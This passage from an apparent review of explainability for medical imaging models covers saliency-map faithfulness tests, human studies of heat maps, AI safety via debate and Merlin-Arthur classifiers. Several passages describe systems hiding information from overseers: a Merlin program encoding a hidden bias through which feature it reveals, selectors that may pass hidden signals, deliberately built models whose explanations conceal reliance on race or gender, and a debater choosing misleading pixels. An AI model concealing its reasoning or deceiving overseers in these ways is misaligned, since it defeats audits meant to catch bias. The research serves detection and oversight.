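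Setting the other features to a single baseline is a rather arbitrary way to hide them. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, instead vary them at random. For a model Φ with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, they call a set S δ-relevant if

$$P_y\big(\Phi(y) = \Phi(x) \mid y_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta$$

Suppose the features in a set S keep the patient's values and a fair coin decides every other feature. S is a partial explanation if the model's output then stays the same with probability at least δ. For a patient with both of the two findings a model uses, keeping one finding preserves the output with probability 1/2 if the model requires both (AND), and with certainty if either is enough (OR). At δ = 0.9, the smallest such set therefore contains two findings under AND and only one under OR.

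But under OR there are two such sets, one for each finding. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), which studies sets that fix the output with certainty, notes that a single decision can have several minimal sets of different sizes. A doctor who sees one of them may wrongly conclude that the findings outside it played no part.

Small sets of features would make good explanations if software could find them. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems they describe as "beyond the scope of conventional computing". The problem is hard because the number of candidate sets doubles with every added feature, and checking one candidate exactly means counting over all the ways to fill in the remaining features.

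Sampling resolves the second source of difficulty. By their formula, 220 runs of the model are enough to tell a set that reaches δ from one that falls short by more than 0.1, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right. The first source of difficulty remains. Returning all d features is useless, and that answer can be up to d times larger than necessary. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better answer, meaning one within a factor of d^{1−α} of the smallest possible set, for any fixed α above zero.

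These are worst-case results, and the networks used in hospitals may be easier cases. A quick search could well find a small set for a particular X-ray, but there would be no guarantee that a smaller or quite different set doesn't exist. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports practical success for restricted types of model when the goal is a set from which no feature can be dropped, rather than the smallest set. For images, the coin tosses are perhaps the more serious weakness, because they turn the rest of an X-ray into noise, and a model's behavior on noise is weak evidence of how it behaves on real patients' X-rays.

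### How readers fill the gap

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes between the evidence a method extracts from a model and the interpretation someone gives it, and argues that the evidence has no inherent meaning. Tan similarly argues that highlighted text doesn't explain anything on its own, because highlights identify the evidence but not how it leads to the label, which the reader has to work out.

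Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list what people might take a highlight to mean. Most of the likely readings treat it either as a summary containing everything that informed the decision, or as evidence picked out afterwards to support a decision that rested on more. If the highlight is a summary, someone disputing the decision can object that the model ignored something outside it, but if it is only supporting evidence, the model may have used that information.

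Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a language system with two networks. A selector highlights some words, and a predictor then receives only those words and chooses the label. The highlight is faithful in the usual sense, because the predictor received nothing else. But the selector processes the whole text and may already have determined the label. They imagine a review that praises a film about the history of Iran but says the writer was "disappointed" that it was so short. The selector responds to "Iran", which was associated with negative reviews in its training data, and passes on "disappointed". The predictor then labels the review "negative". A reader sees an understandable mistake about one word and has no sign that the name of a country caused it.

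Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether the choice of words could carry a hidden signal by training another network to predict the systems' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, this network was right 54% of the time for one system and 69% for another, where guessing would get 50%. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the systems' predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

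Their remedy reverses the order, so the model decides on the full text before a selector picks a highlight. The software then checks that the model gives the same answer from the highlight alone. This lets the reader safely treat the highlight as supporting evidence, but not as a summary. In the OR example, a highlight containing either finding alone would pass the check and leave out the other.

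Readers can misinterpret even what a highlight shows directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with every word shaded in red. For each sentence, participants rated how important one of the words had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so participants should have based their ratings on colour alone. Colour had by far the largest effect, but ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and with the strength of the word's emotional tone. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they found it unclear why a full stop would matter.

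Word length again affected how important people thought a word was in a German study with 25 people and in a third study, with 60 people, that used real Integrated Gradients values. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect, which suggests that people had partly been responding to the size of the coloured area. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found the word-length effect in 100 new participants, and also found that the shading of a neighbouring word changes how important a word seems. For example, the colour of "New" can affect how people rate "York".

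All these participants were lay people reading text. Radiologists have far more practice at reading images, so they may not make the same errors to the same degree. But comparing a large faint patch with a small intense one on an X-ray poses a similar problem, and experts could be more inclined than lay people to discount a highlight that seems medically pointless, because they have firmer views about what ought to matter.

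### People leave things out too

One defence of heat maps is that human explanations are incomplete too. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Miller's review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect to hear only one or two of the many causes. For example, a doctor usually explains a diagnosis of pneumonia without first describing the physics of X-rays.

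Tan adds that people often explain their own reasoning poorly. They can predict that a car will start when they turn the key without being able to explain why, and someone who prefers a candidate because of race may sincerely cite legitimate qualifications. If hospitals rejected every explanation that was incomplete or possibly inaccurate, they would have to reject their doctors' explanations too.

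This defence shows that an explanation needn't be complete, but it is weaker for heat maps. A person selects causes to suit the listener's question and what the listener already knows, whereas a heat map usually selects features by the size of a number. A colleague who points at the lower left lung has also had training similar to the radiologist's, so she can guess fairly well what he saw there. If she can't, she can ask him, and he can say that he means the blurred border and that he has ruled out heart failure. She has no similar basis for guessing what a network detected, and most software doesn't let her ask anything further.

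Choosing which reasons to include also gives the explainer power. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can pick reasons that discourage people from questioning a decision, for instance by citing an acceptable feature that stands in for a forbidden one. They want explanations that people can argue with. Rudin would rather avoid the problem with models that people can follow directly. She thinks this is possible for most high-stakes decisions, but accepts that it is much harder for images than for tables of data.

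### Testing a selection with an opponent

Courts deal with selective evidence by letting the other side present its own. *AI safety via debate* (2018) applies this idea to supervising AI systems that have knowledge their human judge lacks, and tests a small version with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs have access to the whole picture, while the judge, a neural network, starts with none of it. One program argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each must name its digit at the start. They then take turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They can't falsify a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead. The judge picks whichever of the two digits gets the higher score.

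| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, digits named first | Honest side wins, digits not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% looks larger than it should because the judge alone had to choose among ten digits, while the judge of the debate chose between two. But the experiment counted a picture as a win for the honest side only if that side beat all nine possible lies. The last column is a closer comparison with the judge alone, because the judge there also chose among all ten digits. Any mistake counted as a win for the liar, yet the honest side still did better than random pixels.

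The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The rules probably caused this, because players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest player could have refuted the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the game didn't allow it. Heat maps have the same limitation, because they don't show what is missing from an image.

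No people took part in this experiment, apart from some informal games with photographs of cats and dogs. Later studies with human judges, mostly on questions about texts, have had mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists two in which short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, and a later one in which debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 in their place. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers behind the successful study thought their result differed because their judges could ask questions, could decide when the debate ended, and couldn't read the text at all. A radiologist sees the whole X-ray, so her position is less like that of those judges, although she can't see the model's workings.

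*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2022) includes the opponent in the model's training. A classifier called Arthur sees only a small part of each input. One program, Merlin, selects parts that lead Arthur to the right class, while another, Morgana, selects parts that lead it to the wrong one. Arthur gets no information about which program made the selection, and it may answer "Don't know".

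Suppose that every picture shows either a boat or an island, and that all of them contain both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can agree on a code in which Merlin selects the sea if the picture shows a boat and the sky if it shows an island. Arthur is then always right, even though sea and sky appear in both classes. Morgana breaks the code by sending Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, which he mistakes for an island. Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to sea and sky, so for a picture of a boat, Merlin has to select something that only boats have.

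This leads to a guarantee about precision, which is the probability that another input containing the same highlighted part belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the highest rate, in either class, at which Arthur fails to give the right answer with Merlin's selections, and ε_s the highest rate at which Morgana fools him. Then

$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \kappa\,\varepsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

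B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α measures Morgana's success at finding misleading parts relative to Merlin's success at finding helpful ones. If both error rates are 5% and the other quantities equal 1, the average precision is at least 90%. Developers can measure the error rates on test data, so nobody has to judge the highlights by eye.

The weak point is κ, which measures an awkward pattern in the data. Imagine six fish and six fruits. One class has a picture of each fish alone and one picture of all the fruits together. The other has a picture of each fruit alone and one picture of all the fish together. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so none of them reveals the class by itself. Yet Arthur can treat fish as a sign of the first class and fruit as a sign of the second, and fail on only two of the fourteen pictures. Here κ is 6. With error rates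 of 5%, raising κ from 1 to 10 lowers the guarantee from 90% to about 60%. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound they got by assuming that κ and α cause no trouble.

They also tried to make the system hide a bias. They trained it on census records to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one of twelve features, and penalised him for revealing sex. Without protection against Morgana, Merlin evaded the penalty by revealing education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could tell a person's sex from which feature he was shown. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty made him hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, and the discrimination stopped.

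The approach requires a model trained in this way, so a hospital can't use it to certify the heat map of a product already in use. The theory covers only two classes, and the experiments used small datasets and no medical images. An auditor could test a suitable model with her own version of Morgana, but the result would mean little if her version were much weaker than the developer's Merlin.

The guarantee also concerns what a highlighted part reveals about the class in the data, and that part may have nothing to do with the disease. The researchers removed marital status and relationship from the census records because both are closely tied to sex. When they left them in, Merlin could use them instead. Similarly, if a hospital's tag appeared only on the X-rays of pneumonia patients, it would have a precision of 100% and Morgana couldn't exploit it. But the highlight would show the tag,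 and a radiologist would know at once that it isn't a sign of pneumonia.

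## Machine tests of whether saliency maps are faithful

Heat maps from a model that wasn't trained against an opponent like Morgana come without any guarantee, but researchers can still test them without asking for anyone's opinion. They change the model or the image and measure what happens to the map or the output. All the common tests have faults, and two tests can rank the same explanation methods in opposite orders.

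### Scrambling the model

A map that shows how a model reached its output should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has only memorised its training set, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. If a model trained on randomly assigned CT diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps couldn't be explaining the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

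Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. These maps look sharp and convincing, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

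The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in the map, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the signs were included. A radiologist whose software hides the signs could therefore fail to notice that a map came from a network with randomised layers.

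Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result. In a picture of a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so even a perfect method might give similar maps for a trained and an untrained network. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. The untrained network's maps covered both objects, while the trained network's maps covered only the espresso. This held for the plain gradient and for Guided Backprop, the method that had failed the original test. However, their evidence consists of example maps that readers have to judge by eye.

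The scoring has a fault too. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after scrambling with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, and count a low value as a pass. For two matching patches, A and B, SSIM multiplies a comparison of their average values by a comparison of their patterns:

$$\text{pattern similarity} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

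The covariance, cov(A, B), is high when both patches are bright in the same places. The variances measure how much the values differ within each patch, and c is a small constant. If the two maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the fraction and SSIM are also close to zero. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise therefore does very well on the test, although it contains no information about any model. Gradient maps of deep networks are rather noisy, which helps them pass.

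Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the network's weights are randomised. Randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should be blank in the maps from before and after randomising. Some networks also have shortcuts that carry signals past a layer. Randomising that layer may hardly change the output, in which case a faithful map should hardly change either.

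They compared the scrambling test with a test that covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the covering test but ranked below them on the scrambling test. So it would be a mistake to choose a method by how much its maps change when the weights are scrambled. But a map that stays the same when every weight is random is hard to defend, unless the image contains only one thing to highlight. Recent work uses the scrambling test more modestly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check and acknowledges its shortcomings.

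The same method can also pass on one network and fail on another. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) ran the check on Integrated Gradients maps for three chest X-ray networks. The correlations were −0.16, 0.26 and 0.51, and they counted the last as a marginal failure. A hospital would therefore need the result for its own model.

### Removing what the map highlights

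Another approach changes the image instead of the model. If a highlighted patch drove the pneumonia score, covering it should lower the score more than covering another patch of the same size. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) set out the two usual versions of this test, deletion and insertion. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important according to the map, runs the model after each step and plots the score. A small area under the curve counts as a good result. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

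In an invented example, a model gives an X-ray made up of four patches a pneumonia score of 0.90. A developer removes the patches in the order the map ranks them, then repeats the test with many random orders and averages the results. She does this twice, once with a grey fill that the model hardly reacts to and once with black squares.

| Order and fill | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | Area |
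|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order, grey | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random order, grey | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Map's order, black | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Random order, black | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area in the first row is

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + \tfrac{0.10}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

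With the grey fill, the map does much better than random deletion. With black squares, the area under its deletion curve is even smaller, but random deletion does almost as well, so the smaller area doesn't show that the map is better. The model wasn't trained on X-rays with black squares, and its score drops sharply wherever one is placed.

This happened on real data when Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

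Their remedy was to remove and retrain. For each explanation method, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained five networks from scratch on the damaged images, and measured how far accuracy fell. They repeated this at five levels of damage on three collections of photographs. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the model.

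The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than the random ranking at every level of damage, and no better than the edge filter. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

Retraining has a drawback, because the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the map. The result shows how much information about the label remained in the images, but the original model may have used only part of it. Redundant features can also make a good map score poorly, as with the alarm that either of two findings could trigger. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation and test many levels of deletion so that they can see a sudden drop in accuracy once the last redundant feature is gone.

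Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a less obvious flaw in tests that remove the highlighted pixels and retrain the network. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the test replaces the object with a grey area. The retrained network can then answer from the position of the grey area alone, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

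Rong and colleagues measured this leak by training a network on only the shapes of the removed areas, using small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that had the full pictures. They then reduced the leak by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed area hard to detect.

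The new fill changed the rankings and made them more consistent between two versions of the test. In one, researchers delete the most important pixels first, and a good map makes accuracy fall quickly. In the other, they delete the least important pixels first, and a good map keeps accuracy high. Across eight methods, the correlation between the two versions' rankings rose from −0.01 with the constant fill to 0.61 with the new one. When the most important pixels were deleted first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients moved from last to first among four variants. The squared version and VarGrad, the two winners in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, took the last two places. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to about 33 seconds.

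No fill has solved the problem. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) finds that established tests on real images still either use unfamiliar inputs or leak information. To avoid both problems, it trains its networks on images with randomly placed gaps. Deletion and insertion tests can also disagree. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do well in deletion and spread-out maps in insertion, so a developer who reports only one test can unintentionally favour a method.

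### Four ways of hiding part of a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much these choices matter for a medical model. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their model was a vision transformer, a network that divides images into patches and calculates attention weights, which set how much information each patch takes from the others. They compared seven explanation methods based on gradients, attention weights or both.

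They removed patches in steps of 5%, in four ways. Three filled the patches with a black far darker than anything in the scans, an equally extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patches from the network's calculation, so it needs no artificial value. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for random order and four of the saliency methods, where lower is better.

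| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best methods barely beat random deletion, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all four methods clearly beat random deletion. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the columns. The gap widened mostly because random deletion did much less damage when patches were masked instead of blacked out. If a paper reported only Grad-CAM's 0.347 with black patches, readers could not know that random deletion scored 0.355.

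Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four. That seems right for transformers, but masking can't be applied directly to networks without an attention step, including the convolutional ones for which Grad-CAM was designed. Any developer can instead fill patches with the darkest value in the scan, which separated Grad-CAM from random deletion almost as well.

Which method scored better also depended on how much of the curve they counted. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole curve. Over the first 30% of deletions, which test only the most highlighted areas, Gradient Attention Rollout had a small lead (0.110 against 0.117, with 0.173 for random order; lower is better). Grad-CAM led in the insertion test. The margins of error overlapped each time, so neither method was reliably better.

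Some methods produce a separate map for each of the three diagnoses, while maps built from attention alone are the same for all three. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three diagnoses. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the area for random order. Part of its advantage had come from using a map specific to the diagnosis, so a comparison that mixes the two kinds of map can easily mislead.

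Nobody could have predicted the methods' scores by looking at their maps. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in the malignant example the researchers show, yet their scores differed a good deal. The two best methods produced noticeably different maps for a scan without a lesion.

The study covers one task and one network, which was right in only 57% of test cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation of a mediocre model should still be faithful, because faithfulness concerns what the model does. They accept that the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

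### Comparing the map with a known answer

It would be simpler to check a map against what the model actually used. Researchers can do this by designing a task in which only one part of the image determines the label, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trains models to respond to a planted pattern for the same reason, and later experiments plant spurious features to test whether people notice them. But a method that finds a planted pattern may still fail on the faint, overlapping signs in a real X-ray.

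Medical researchers more often compare the map with a radiologist's outline of the disease, but the model may have used something outside that outline. If a pneumonia model relies on the tag in the corner of the film, a faithful map highlights the tag and scores zero, while an unfaithful map that highlights the opacity gets full marks. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion partly because boxes drawn by people cannot show the true cause of a model's decision. A match with the outline shows that the map is plausible and its location clinically correct. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there is some other reason to think the model used the diseased area.

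*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It tested seven methods on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to provide a human benchmark for the maps. The first measure was the area where two outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The second was the hit rate, or how often the brightest point of the map, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline.

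Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The overlap gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and tended to be larger when findings were small, numerous or complicated in shape. Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation. The researchers counted only X-rays on which the model had detected the finding, so missed diagnoses didn't lower the maps' scores.

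The model was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and wires, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the team suspected that one cause was stretching the maps from 14 by 14 cells to images of roughly 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Another possible reason is that the model may recognise a device from a short piece of it or from something nearby, in which case a faithful map should miss most of the outline. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the map is at fault. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-led the work, told reporters that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The results support that warning for anyone who uses a map to locate disease, but they don't show how faithful the maps were.

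Zain and colleagues later examined what the maps show when the model is wrong. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three newer chest X-ray models and compared them with boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. Even for correct predictions, at most 15.3% of the attribution fell inside the boxes. When a model named the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on abnormal areas more than chance would predict. One model's maps highlighted just over half of the findings that the model missed. A map that highlights a real abnormality therefore gives a radiologist little reason to conclude that the label is right. The study used a single dataset and had to leave out three important findings, including collapsed lung.

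Mammography researchers have done even less testing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) systematically reviewed 14 studies. Five had checked only whether the explanations looked plausible, seven had taken measurements on their own data, and two had taken them on outside data. None had tested how the explanations affected the people reading the mammograms. In one benchmark, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion 41% of the time.

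### When the methods disagree

When there is no known answer to check against, a developer might trust what several explanation methods agree on, but the methods can disagree. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to a network that predicts diabetes from a table of measurements. For one patient whom the network classed as diabetic, the gradient ranked family history first. SHAP ranked glucose first and counted body mass index against diabetes. LIME and Integrated Gradients both counted glucose and body mass index in favour of diabetes, but an important factor against it was insulin for LIME and blood pressure for Integrated Gradients.

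Several measures quantify such differences. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and sign agreement is the share that also have the same sign. If two explanations both list glucose and body mass index as their top two features but give body mass index opposite signs, feature agreement is 1 and sign agreement is 1/2. A doctor would presumably care more about sign agreement.

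Neither agreement nor disagreement among the four explanations proves whether any of them is right. The methods measure different things, so their results can differ without any being wrong, and two methods can agree because they share a fault, such as a tendency to highlight edges. The doctor can conclude that "the model's reasons" depend on which method somebody chose before she saw the screen. Faithfulness tests can't easily settle which explanation to trust, because the tests also give conflicting results. Rong and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of such tests that found an "alarmingly low agreement".

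### Telling equally accurate models apart

A hospital might have to choose between two equally accurate pneumonia models, one that relies on the opacity and one on the tag. Explanations would be useful if they revealed this difference. Rawal and colleagues ask whether the usual scoring methods give higher scores to explanations that do so. They call a group of models with similar predictions a Rashomon set.

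Scores based on a fixed right answer can fail at this even for very simple models. Suppose one model computes 0.7a + 0.3b and another computes 0.5a + 0.3b, and they make nearly the same predictions. The usual score treats the weights as the right answer and checks whether the explanation puts the features in the same order with the same signs. In both models *a* has the larger weight and both weights are positive, so any explanation gets the same score for either model. The score would stay the same even if *a* mattered a thousand times as much as *b*. A radiologist's outline is a cruder right answer, because a map of the opacity scores well for both pneumonia models, including the one that uses the tag.

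Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output:

1. It takes the top few features from the explanation of one patient's result.
2. It finds the patients in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone.
3. It predicts the model's output for this patient from the model's outputs for those neighbours.
4. It repeats this for every patient and reports how often the prediction was right.

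AXE uses only real cases, so unlike a deletion test it never depends on how the model reacts to artificial ones.

A developer can deliberately build a model for which standard methods produce misleading explanations. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten such models for lending and criminal justice, all of which based their decisions on race or gender. They wrote competing explanations by hand, some correctly putting the protected characteristic first and others putting a harmless feature first. AXE gave the correct explanations the higher score for all ten models. For one lending model, the correct explanations scored 1.00 and the false ones 0.68. Two other measures, which alter features and record the change in output much as deletion does, failed for some of the models, one for three and the other for seven.

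This is a strong result for a hard case, but it doesn't make AXE a general measure of faithfulness. If two blood tests always rise and fall together and the model uses only one, an explanation that names the unused test scores nearly as well as one that names the used test. AXE can also penalise an accurate account of the model's arithmetic. In the earlier example of a model that subtracts a disturbance from a measurement, Integrated Gradients ranks the disturbance first for a healthy patient. The disturbance alone can't predict the output, so AXE using only the top feature would do no better than guessing. The study also covers only tabular data, and it is not obvious how to find similar patients from a few pixels of an X-ray.

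### What a high score allows an expert to infer

Suppose a vendor tells a radiologist that its heat maps have a deletion score of 0.34. She can't interpret that score until she knows what random deletion scored on the same images with the same fill. In the breast MRI study, 0.34 would have been barely better than random deletion with black patches but far better with attention masking.

If the maps beat random deletion by a wide margin, and the fill did not itself disrupt the model's output, she can infer that the highlighted areas affect this model's output more than other areas do, on average, for images like those in the test. That gives her some reason to treat a bright patch over a chest drain as a warning about the model. The test also lets the committee that buys software reject an explanation method that does no better than chance.

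An average faithfulness score doesn't tell a doctor whether the map for today's patient is faithful. A developer could run the deletion test on that X-ray, but deleting an area that the model used may not change its output if other findings support the same diagnosis, so she shouldn't assume that the unmarked areas played no part. A high score also doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be right, because a map can accurately show which areas led the model to a wrong diagnosis. Only experiments with people can show whether she would understand the model better with a high-scoring map than with a low-scoring one.

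## Experiments on whether people learn what the model does

If faithful maps teach people how a model works, people who study them should get better at predicting its output. Most experiments on this have compared existing explanation methods, whose maps differ in both appearance and faithfulness, so either could explain a better result. Baer and colleagues instead made their own heat maps, with errors of a known size, and tested them on 200 people.

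### Maps with errors of a known size

Participants looked at jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each line was a random walk of 200 points, to which the researchers had added a feature 30 points wide, either a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't tell by eye which one counted. A heat map marked the place but didn't show what to look for there, so they still had to work out the rule.

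Participants made 20 predictions and learned after each one what the AI had decided. Then they made 20 test predictions without feedback. One group's maps highlighted exactly the right stretch of the line. For the other three groups, the researchers slid the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. The maps otherwise looked the same.

Prior knowledge didn't help with such lines, and the task didn't use a trained network. The researchers had written the rule themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation was and didn't need to estimate it with a deletion test.

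| Share of the highlight in the right place | Mean accuracy in the test | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of .500. The difference between the top two groups is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost three answers in 20. The drop in accuracy between the 85% and 70% groups is statistically significant. Accuracy hardly changed between the 70% and 55% groups, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of two answers in 20. They interpret this pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. Accuracy levels off below that threshold at least partly because the 70% group was already close to guessing.

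With fully correct maps, some people scored very well and others did no better than chance, which the averages don't show. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above .75. Worse maps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

A surprisingly small error was enough. In the 70% group, the highlight was off by nine points on a line of 200. One possible reason is that a shifted highlight over a peak covers more of one slope than the other. The researchers shifted it left or right at random, so the same class could look different each time.

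Some people who predicted the answers well still did not describe the rule correctly. In the group with fully correct maps, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test answers right. Twelve of them described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other eleven may have struggled to put a shape into words. Others may have learned to use the map without understanding the AI. If so, a doctor who predicts a model well could still give her colleagues a false account of it.

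People judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, where hardly anyone could state the rule. Ratings of the explanations were related to accuracy only when the maps were fully correct.

Every group saw a map, so the experiment can't show whether a map that is 70% correct is worse than no map. Real maps also err in ways other than being shifted sideways. A hospital couldn't use the threshold because nobody knows where its own maps would fall on this scale, and a deletion score doesn't convert into a percentage of overlap with the right answer.

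### Earlier studies with photographs

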